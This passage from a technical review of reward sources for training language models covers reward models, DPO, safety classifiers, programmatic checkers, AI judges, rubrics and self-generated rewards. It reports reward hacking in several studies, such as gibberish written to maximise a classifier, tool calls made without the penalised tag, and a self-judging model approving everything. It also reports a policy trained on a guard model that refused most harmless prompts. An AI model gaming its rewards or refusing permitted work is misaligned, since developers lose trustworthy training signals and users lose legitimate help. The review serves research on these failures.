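- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) counts each ranking error according to how much it would harm training. This usually predicts results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak.

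*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a much closer link between its scores and results after PPO, but it tests how well reward models match individual users' preferences. For general use, a short training run with the actual policy is a more direct test than any benchmark.

### Reward models that write a critique first

An ordinary reward model computes its score in a single pass. A generative reward model first writes an assessment of the replies, then gives a score or names the better one. It can check a calculation or go through the user's instructions one by one before giving a result, and developers can read the assessment. But it has to write an assessment for every reply in training. If it only names the better of two replies, developers also have to turn its choices into numbers, for example by counting how often each reply wins. Comparing every pair in a group of eight replies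 takes 28 assessments.

Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones on benchmarks. The gap was already small in the 2025 results for RewardBench 2. An ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters led with 84.1%, ahead of a specialised judge at 82.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. Gemini scored higher in mathematics, at 89.8% against 77.6%. In 2026, *R-Align* reported 87.9% for Qwen3-14B as a generative reward model, but it describes its tests as choosing between two replies, which is easier than choosing from four.

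Much of the work in 2026 concerns the quality of the critique. A model trained only to pick the right reply can pick it for bad reasons, which may not hold for new text. *EnGRICH* (2026) also gives credit for the reasons. For each pair of replies, a language model lists one to five decisive points that a good critique should mention. A second model then checks the critique against this list without seeing which reply the critique favoured.

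*Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to reconsider its assessment before giving a final score. The model gets the highest reward for correcting a wrong score and the lowest for abandoning a right one. In early experiments, it tried to exploit its own reward by writing only about the scoring criteria, so generative reward models can also learn to exploit the rewards used to train them.

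Other researchers combine the two designs. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a model writes its own criteria, assesses each reply and scores it from 0.0 to 10.0. An ordinary reward model then reads the replies and the whole assessment, and computes its own score from its hidden state just before each written number. This score can distinguish two replies that both received a written 7.5.

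### Doing without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It starts from the earlier result that the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\rho)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\rho(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\rho(y_r\mid x)}\Big)$$

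The implied reward of a reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the reply's probability. Suppose $\beta$ = 0.1 and training has made the chosen reply 20 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The implied gap is 0.1 × (3.00 + 0.69) = 0.37, which predicts that 59% of raters would prefer the chosen reply. For a prediction of 73%, the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A 200-token reply becomes that much more likely if each token becomes about 5% more likely.

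DPO's implied reward works like any other preference score, and *RewardBench* tests it alongside ordinary reward models. In its basic form, DPO learns only from a fixed set of replies. This makes training simpler and less compute-intensive, but the policy gets no feedback on new mistakes it makes as it changes. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, DPO raised the policy's average score on nine tests from 54.1 to 60.3. PPO with a well-matched reward model reached about the same level, and its best run did slightly better.

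## Classifiers as the source of reward

A classifier is a neural network that gives the probability that a text belongs to a fixed category, such as positive, toxic or in breach of a rule. Companies already use classifiers to sort reviews and filter harmful content, so a developer who uses one to supply the reward may not need new labels.

### Labels for one text or for two

A classifier learns from labels on single texts, while a preference model learns from labels that record which of two replies to the same prompt is better. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a system that uses both kinds of model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies, and its safety model on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and the matching model supplied the reward for replies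 to it.

A classifier's score has an absolute meaning because each response is labeled on its own. A classifier of correct answers should give low scores to two wrong dates for the fall of the Berlin Wall, whereas a preference model only has to score one above the other. This advantage is mostly lost when the score is used as a reward, since only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the expected update. The absolute level still matters when developers set a threshold or combine several scores.

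The boundary between classifiers and reward models is not sharp. The outcome reward models that Uesato and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect solutions are technically classifiers. The survey by Yang and colleagues has no separate class for them among its sources of reward.

A preference model can also be turned into a classifier. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a reference reply for each prompt and call another reply good if people would prefer it to the reference. A reply that scores 2 points above the reference then has a 0.88 probability of being good. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Both kinds of model return one number, which the training algorithm handles in the same way, so the practical difference between them is what their labels measured.

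### Probability or log-odds

The last layer of a classifier produces a logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability $p$. The logit equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and developers can use either number as the reward. Increasing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.999 changes it by only about 0.1 but raises the log-odds from 2.2 to 6.9. A log-odds reward can therefore still rise substantially as text becomes more extreme, even when the text already clearly belongs to the category.

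A third option is the logarithm of the probability, $\log p$. For each reward, the table shows how much more the best policy favours the higher-scoring of two texts than the starting model does, under a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 1$.

| Probabilities of the two texts | Reward is $p$ | Reward is $\log p$ | Reward is log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.10 times | 100 times | 111 times |
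| 0.9 and 0.999 | 1.10 times | 1.11 times | 111 times |

Wang and colleagues argue for using $\log p$ as the reward. A reader would see little difference between texts scored 0.99 and 0.999, and a learned model probably can't tell them apart reliably, but a reward of log-odds makes the higher-scoring text ten times as likely relative to the other. They also rely on the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, in which a reward of $\log p$ at $\beta$ = 1 weights each text by its probability of being good. Log-odds would weight it by $p/(1-p)$, which has no upper limit.

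*SHIFT* (2026), a study of video models, argues for using log-odds (logits) as the reward instead of probabilities. If four outputs have logits of 6, 7, 8 and 9, their probabilities all lie between 0.997 and 1. Subtracting the group's average leaves almost nothing to learn from, and training effectively stalled in the study. The researchers used the raw logits and capped the advantages to limit the effect of extreme scores. Probabilities also flatten near 0, which is a more serious problem because those outputs have the most room to improve. The logarithm of the probability avoids the flattening near 0, since it is about −6 at a logit of −6 and −9 at a logit of −9.

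The choice also matters when a developer adds scores for several properties. Suppose one reply has a 0.9 chance of being helpful and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The log-odds sum to 4.39 for each reply, so the second reply's harmlessness fully makes up for its poor helpfulness. With $\log p$, the best policy favours the first reply by a factor of 1.8, which is the ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45. If the two judgments are independent, these products are the chances that each reply is both helpful and harmless.

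Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using preference models converted as described above. At every strength of KL penalty, adding the converted scores improved the policy more than adding the raw ones. With the raw scores, quality fell once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Other models judged the results, so the evidence about human readers is indirect. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar curve from economics, steep for low scores and flat for high ones. It also reports that this made models more helpful and less harmful than a weighted average did.

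### A review classifier against human comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues compared a classifier with human judgment on one task, continuing passages from books in a positive tone. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, and its log-odds were the reward.

Without a KL penalty, the policy reached an average score of about +8, which corresponds to a probability of 99.97%, by writing gibberish. Continuations of three unrelated passages all contained the words "These These These sound flowed instantly". A bonus for more varied output produced different gibberish with the same score. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so it had little basis for giving such text a low score.

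With the penalty, the classifier-trained policy wrote readable text, but raters preferred a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons by 77% to 23%. In each comparison, a person chose the best of four continuations. Three raters voted on each of the 1,024 passages in the final test. In the published samples, the classifier-trained policy sometimes wrote lines that would suit a product review, such as "I love this. I love this whole room." The other policy tended to describe people who smiled or had good hearts.

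The test favoured the human comparisons, because workers from the same company made the comparisons and cast the final votes. The classifier came from a different task, judging whether a customer liked a product. The result is therefore good evidence against borrowing a classifier from another setting, but weaker evidence about one built for the task. Using comparisons instead of scores made little difference in a simulation by Ziegler and colleagues. When a simulated rater always chose the text with the higher classifier score, training on 20,000 to 60,000 choices raised that score almost as much as using it directly as the reward.

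The human data were also noisy. The table shows how often two people chose the same text as the best of four.

| Who chose | Positive tone | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Agreement of 38% is a kappa of only 0.17 after correcting for chance. The human-trained policy still won, probably because many of the raters' errors cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. The classifier's mismatch with the task affected every score in the same way, so more training could not average it out.

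Raters also shared a blind spot for copying in the summaries described earlier. Policies trained on 60,000 comparisons copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet raters preferred their summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Raters preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries, by 55% to 45% for posts and 60% to 40% for articles. The instructions had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

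### Sparrow's rule model

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a classifier specifically to detect when DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow broke its rules. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. Participants received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then marked whether it had. The team used these labels to train the classifier, which they called a rule model. It takes a conversation and a rule in plain words and returns the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. An AI judge can also apply written rules, but it isn't trained on such labels.

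Narrow questions were easier for both people and the classifier. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, raters' agreement was 0.53 on specific rules and 0.37 on whether a conversation was harmful in general. The rule model ranked a conversation with a violation above one without in 85% of cases, compared with 77% for a classifier that did not see the rules. With half the training data, these figures fell to 81% and 69%. The comparisons used only 538 conversations, including the test set.

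A rule model does not measure usefulness, so a reply like "I can't answer that" can score well because it breaks no rule. Glaese and colleagues therefore averaged the scores for all rules and added a preference model's score, after scaling both to a similar range. Training on the preference score alone produced replies that people preferred much more often, but it also increased rule-breaking. Adding the rule scores reduced rule-breaking, as did including hostile conversations in training, and doing both worked best. The final system, which also picked the best of eight replies, broke the target rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

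Averaging over rules can hide a serious violation. If a reply has a 1% chance of keeping one rule and is certain to keep the other 22, the average probability is still 0.96. The team used the geometric mean to pick among finished replies. It is 0.82 here, so it penalises the violation more heavily.

Training did not fix violations of five rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues think this is partly because they had collected less data on these sensitive topics. In a separate test, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

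The rule model also scores one conversation at a time, so it misses patterns across many. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test and from 0.05 to 0.10 on another. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means always favouring the stereotype. The increase came from the whole training process, and much of it seems to reflect the chatbot saying "I don't know" less often.

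### Safety classifiers since 2025

Developers now often take the reward from a guard model, a classifier built to detect harmful prompts and replies. The Qwen team at Alibaba tested what happens when this is the only reward. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team trained the small model Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 if the guard model labelled both the reasoning and the reply safe, and 0 otherwise. A second version used a hybrid reward, in which $h$ is the score from a model of helpfulness:

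- an unsafe reply gets $h$ or −10, whichever is lower,
- a refusal gets $h$ or −5, whichever is lower,
- any other reply gets $h$.

A safe, useful reply that scores 3 keeps that score, but a refusal that scores 3 drops to −5. The team measured safety with an AI judge and WildGuard, a different guard model, to avoid testing the policy with its own reward. The table gives the results without written reasoning.

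| Model | Safe, AI judge | Safe, WildGuard | Refusals | Wins in general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard model as the only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

When the guard model alone supplied the reward, the policy became safe by refusing nearly everything. The test had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate was calculated over all of them, the policy must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts. Scores in mathematics, programming and science hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. The hybrid reward avoided this excessive refusal, although the AI judge's and WildGuard's safety scores for that version differ by almost 12 points.

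Other systems use the classifier's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a reward equal to the probability a guard model gives to "safe" divided by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe". It also describes a separate reward for correct formatting.

Classifiers can also cover cases that a simple program misses. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalised any reply to a malicious request that contained the tag for calling a tool. The model then tried to call tools without the tag, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise whether a reply was really a refusal. For some properties, however, a count is enough. DeepSeek discouraged R1 from mixing languages by rewarding the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

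### Languages, topics and training texts

Guard models can be small and fast. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, has an average F1 score of 82.0 on English replies, close to the 83.9 of the 8-billion-parameter version. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged). Developers can measure both for each language and topic before using the classifier in training, which is harder to do for a model of overall preference.

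Classifiers can be much less accurate in some languages than in others. WildGuard's F1 for replies is 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic, and its F1 for prompts is 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. A policy trained on its labels could learn to avoid harmful replies in English while getting unreliable rewards in Arabic. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scores 79.3 in English and 78.6 in Arabic on the same replies, so training on more languages can close much of the gap.

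A guard model's low score on a topic may reflect a different definition of harm rather than mistakes. On replies about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, earlier guard models scored between 17.5 and 46.5, while Qwen3Guard scored about 90. The Qwen team created both the test and its labeling policy, and other developers may not consider the same replies harmful. WildGuard also fits the labels of one public English dataset well but is too strict for another. To account for such differences, Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which developers can count as safe or unsafe.

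The mix of training examples also shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive. In theory, doubling the number of safe examples doubles the odds of "safe" for every text. A reply with a 0.45 probability of "safe" then moves to 0.62 and passes a threshold of 0.5, which changes a reward based on the yes-or-no verdict. Log-odds have an advantage as a reward here because they rise by the same 0.69 for every text, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

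A classifier may also rely on superficial cues in its training texts. To prevent this, the Qwen team paired prompts such as "How to make a bomb" with harmless ones such as "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" would not count as a sign of danger. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem comes from the usual training objective, which only requires a model to predict a label. The paper finds that guard models rely on shortcuts, depend on where in a text the evidence appears, and are overconfident. Overconfidence distorts the reward whether a developer uses probabilities, which it crowds near 0 and 1, or log-odds, where it inflates the gaps between scores. The paper's own model estimates how well each of the two labels would explain the whole text and compares the results, so every token counts towards the verdict.

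## Programs and AI judges as the source of reward

Some rewards don't need a network trained to produce them. If a task has a definite result, ordinary code can check it. For other tasks, developers can prompt an existing language model to grade the output, or compute a reward from the policy's own probabilities.

### What a program can check

To check a mathematical answer, a program extracts it from the output, rewrites it in a standard form and compares it with a known answer. To check code, it runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. For example, tests for a function that returns the largest number in a list might require 3 for the list (3, 1, 2) and 5 for the list (5). A function that always returns the first number would pass both tests, and the error would show up only with a further test such as (1, 4).

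A model can also write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, so an accepted proof establishes the formal statement. But the statement may be a bad translation of the original problem. If it assumes that some number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, any conclusion follows, so a valid proof doesn't show that the model solved the original problem.

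The simplest programs check only the format, such as whether an output contains a required heading or is a valid data file.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a system that combines two of these checks. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. The model received an accuracy reward if its boxed answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its program passed the tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between two tags. Nothing else about the reasoning affected the reward. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for these tasks because of the reward hacking described earlier. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

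The rewards for a correct answer and for the correct format had equal weight. If each is worth 1, a group of four outputs might earn 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives GRPO advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The two outputs that earn 1 could be a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the correct format, yet they have the same effect on the update. Once every output follows the format, the format reward adds the same amount to each output's total and no longer affects the update.

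By 2026, most open reasoning models had learned from rewards of this kind, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checkers' errors. NVIDIA's guide for developers lists suitable tasks: exact mathematical answers, code with tests, valid data formats, correct command-line instructions, successful tool calls and results from simulators. Research on these rewards is narrower than their use. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics.

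Developers can use programs to grade answers in more subjects by changing the form of the question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that collected questions about law, physics and social science from the web and made them multiple-choice, so that a program only had to check the chosen option. But with four options, a random guess earns the reward 25% of the time.

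### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

A checker makes a false negative when it rejects correct work and a false positive when it accepts wrong work. Programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer mostly make false negatives. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs of this kind on a strong model's answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the most difficult dataset. For example, typical rules don't recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. The programs also rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. On general science questions, they accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers.

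*TinyV* (2025) found that differences in language, such as ordinary words in an answer, caused the most false negatives, followed by differences in formatting and notation. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected answers in that study were correct. This figure isn't comparable with the 14% above, which is a share of correct answers. Two language models decided which answers were correct, so the 38.5% depends on their accuracy.

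*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model on the same 500 answers. In one problem, the correct answer was 448/15625. The model being tested wrote 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the rule-based checker rejected it because it was not written as a fraction.

| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
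|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 52 of 500 (10.4%) | 0 of 500 |
| Language model | 81 of 500 (16.2%) | 168 of 500 (33.6%) |

These percentages make both checkers look better than they were, because each is a share of all 500 answers. If 300 of the answers were correct, the program rejected 17% of the correct ones, and the language model accepted 84% of the wrong ones.

A program's settings can matter as much as its basic method. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's review rewrote correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms and tested four configurations of common checkers on them. The strictest accepted 53.8% of these answers and the most lenient 95.2%. One configuration also wrongly accepted answers that were off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, which is what would happen if it ignored differences of up to 0.01%.

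Most errors unit tests make are false positives, because the tests cover only some inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, an attacker program allowed repeated attempts found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. Adding tests does not always help. When language models wrote new tests to fill such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were faulty and rejected the correct repair. Reference solutions can also be wrong, as 11% were in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems.

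Errors in scoring formal proofs come from translating the problems into formal language. An audit of five sets of Lean problems reported 4,833 findings. Some statements were trivially true, which inflates scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowers them.

One way to reduce false negatives is to run the program first and have a language model check only the answers the program rejects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the share of correct answers accepted rose by about three percentage points with this method, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. The method made training take 25.7% longer.

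### From Constitutional AI to rule-based rewards

Many tasks have no known answer to check against. For these, an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade outputs, can replace human raters. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own replies to follow these principles, then trained on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chose which of two replies better fitted one of the principles. Its probabilities for the two choices, scaled to sum to 1, became the label, so 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B gave 0.75 in favour of A. These labels replaced human comparisons for harmlessness. A preference model trained on them and on human comparisons for helpfulness supplied the reward.

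In *RLAIF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one policy to summarise texts using labels from a language model and another using labels from people. Readers preferred each policy's summaries to those of the supervised starting model about 70% of the time, and when they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each equally often. Yang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI labels can replace human ones at scale. The study doesn't show that this holds for tasks that the AI judge understands less well than people do.

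An ordinary reward model can be trained on AI feedback. R1's helpfulness model, for example, learned from the choices of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of replies four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than 1. DeepSeek also made sure the chosen and rejected replies had similar lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

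Mu and colleagues at OpenAI gave the judge narrower questions in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They divided the desired behaviour into short statements about a reply, for example that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a helpfulness model. Unlike Sparrow's rule model, a prompted judge lets developers change a rule by rewriting a sentence and refitting the weights.

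### Rubrics

From 2025, many researchers began to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with weights, usually written for a single prompt. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the scoring formula of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

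Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The reply tells the user to call an ambulance (+5).
- It asks when the pain began (+3).
- It recommends a medicine without asking about allergies (−4).

A reply that meets the first and third criteria earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Without the fault, it would earn 5/8 = 0.625. The highest possible reward is 1, for a reply that meets every positive criterion and has no faults. The lowest in this example is −4/8 = −0.5.

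Dividing by 8 puts different prompts on a similar scale. This matters in methods that only subtract the average reward, but it has no effect in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The weights let good points make up for faults. A reply that meets all three criteria recommends a medicine that might be dangerous, yet it earns 0.5, more than the 0.375 for a reply that only asks when the pain began.

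Some rubrics give all criteria the same weight, so the reward is the share of criteria met. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned each instruction into such a rubric before training. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a reply that meets two of these criteria earns 2/3, while an all-or-nothing reward would give it 0. With a language model as judge, training on this reward raised the policy's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. The final scores came from programs that checked exactly whether the instructions were followed.

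Judging many small points and averaging the results also reduces random error, but it rewards incomplete work. Dash and colleagues work out when the benefit outweighs this drawback. Suppose a reply fails at least one of ten requirements, so a strict reward would be 0. A judge that gives one overall verdict and wrongly approves 30% of such replies has an average squared error of 0.30. Another judge checks each requirement separately and is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the reply meets five requirements, this judge's verdicts average about 0.5 and the squared error is 0.26, slightly better than the single verdict. The error grows as the reply comes closer to meeting every requirement, reaching 0.68 when it meets nine.

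The quality of the rubric limits what even a perfect judge can do. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had reference answers and 32.0 when they did not.

### Judges' biases and agreement with people

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) names two well-known biases of AI judges. Self-preference is a tendency to favour text the judge itself wrote, and position bias is a tendency to favour a reply because it comes first or second. Developers can reduce position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge prefers reply A with probability 0.65 when A comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, the average is 0.55. Self-preference is harder to remove because swapping the replies doesn't affect it.

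AI judges agree with people best when they have an answer to compare with. Huang and colleagues checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on whether mathematical answers matched a reference, and found that their agreement with human verdicts had a kappa of 0.93. The kappa among InstructGPT's raters was 0.45, but they had a very different task, comparing the overall quality of replies. Plesner and colleagues had two experts review 50 rubric verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6. Neither found a mistake, though a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

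Weaker judges make many more mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a study that compared a weaker judge with a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the judge wrongly passed criteria at a rate of 10.3% and wrongly failed them at 6.8%. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Another study tested 18 judges on difficult criteria that had caused disagreement. The judges' accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, ranged from 55.7% to 84.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

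AI judges sometimes approve outputs that contain no answer. One test used outputs that contained only a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that usually opens a line of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B approved 80.6% of them, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These are older models, but using several newer ones does not solve the general problem, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models together were only about as useful as two judges whose errors were independent.

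Judges without a reference answer become less reliable as the policy improves. One judge identified 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A judge's accuracy at the start of training may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy later.

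AI judges are much cheaper than human experts, but their prices vary widely. Plesner and colleagues estimate that grading 1,000 HealthBench replies costs $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the open model Gemma 4 26B. At those rates, grading 96,000 outputs from a training run would cost about $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, though the Opus setup also checks one criterion at a time while the Gemma setup checks up to three.

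### Rewards a model supplies for itself

A policy can also supply its own reward, without a known answer or a separate judge. One method rewards confidence, for example through the average log-probability of an output's tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. An output whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 earns −0.11, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69.

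Another method has the policy answer a question several times, then gives a reward of 1 to outputs with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. These rewards can be mostly right even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight outputs give 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The method wrongly rewards the two outputs that give 5 but correctly gives 0 to the other six. Gupta and Joshi report that in the first study of this method, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

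He et al. show that both methods make the policy more certain of what it already tends to write. Suppose 60% of its outputs give answer A and 40% give B. The majority vote then gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e$, which raises A's probability to about 80%. The next vote favours A more strongly, whether or not A is right.

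Rewarding agreement among a policy's own answers helps when its most likely answer is usually correct. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the policy trained on the test questions, without their answers. He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised datasets avoided collapse even when the policy's preferred answers were all wrong at first. On larger datasets, every method they tried first improved the policy and then harmed it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the training settings, so they propose using it to test quickly how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with checked answers.

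Average accuracy can rise even as a policy loses the ability to solve some problems. For example, if a policy solves one problem in 60% of attempts and another in 20%, training on agreement may change these rates to 100% and 0%. The average rises from 40% to 50%, but the policy can no longer solve the second problem. In a study of three models, this kind of training removed the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and added it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

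*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a different reward, called VIGOR. It measures how much the policy's parameters would change if the policy trained on an output as an example, and gives the highest reward to the outputs that would change them least. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics problems.

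| Reward | Mathematics | Code | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.6% | 9.7% | 47.2% |
| Checked answers | 67.1% | 31.5% | 43.2% |
| Confidence | 66.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| VIGOR | 69.8% | 40.4% | 43.1% |

VIGOR did slightly better than rewards from checked answers, but much of the gain may have come from learning to format answers properly. On school mathematics problems, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 43%, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 68%, which suggests that the larger model often failed to give its answers in the expected form. VIGOR also needs a correction for length, because the measured change is about half as large for outputs of 1,000 tokens as for outputs of 250. Without the correction, this difference led the policy to write longer and longer outputs, and its accuracy collapsed.

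When a policy grades its own outputs, training can also make the grader more lenient. Dash and colleagues used one model both to write replies and to judge them against checklists. The model learned to answer "yes" to almost every checklist item, which caused its IFEval score to fall from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Training the model on labelled judgments as well, and penalising it for approving everything, reduced the problem.

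*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become more vulnerable to exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. A little such evidence can help. In one study, checking the most common answer with Lean brought average scores close to those from training on known answers (35.40 against 35.56 for one model). In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

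### The probability of a reference answer

If a dataset contains good reference answers that are hard for a program to compare with the policy's own, the policy can write its reasoning $z$ and receive a reward based on how likely it then is to write the reference answer $a^*$. The reward can be the probability $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$ or its logarithm. The probability equals the average reward the policy would get if it sampled answers after $z$ and received 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer in different words adds nothing to it.

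*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. Both worked about as well as checking the answer, or slightly better, on mathematics problems with short answers. On long answers, the policy learned almost nothing from the plain probability. If better reasoning raises the probability of each token in a 200-token answer from 0.90 to 0.91, the probability of the whole answer rises by only about 0.000000006, while its logarithm rises by 2.2.

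The logarithm worked in every setting tested, but on long answers it only matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The policy also came to write only very short reasoning, and attempts to keep the reasoning long made the results worse. The reward can therefore replace a checker for short answers, but the study gives no evidence that it teaches useful reasoning for long ones.

### Combining sources

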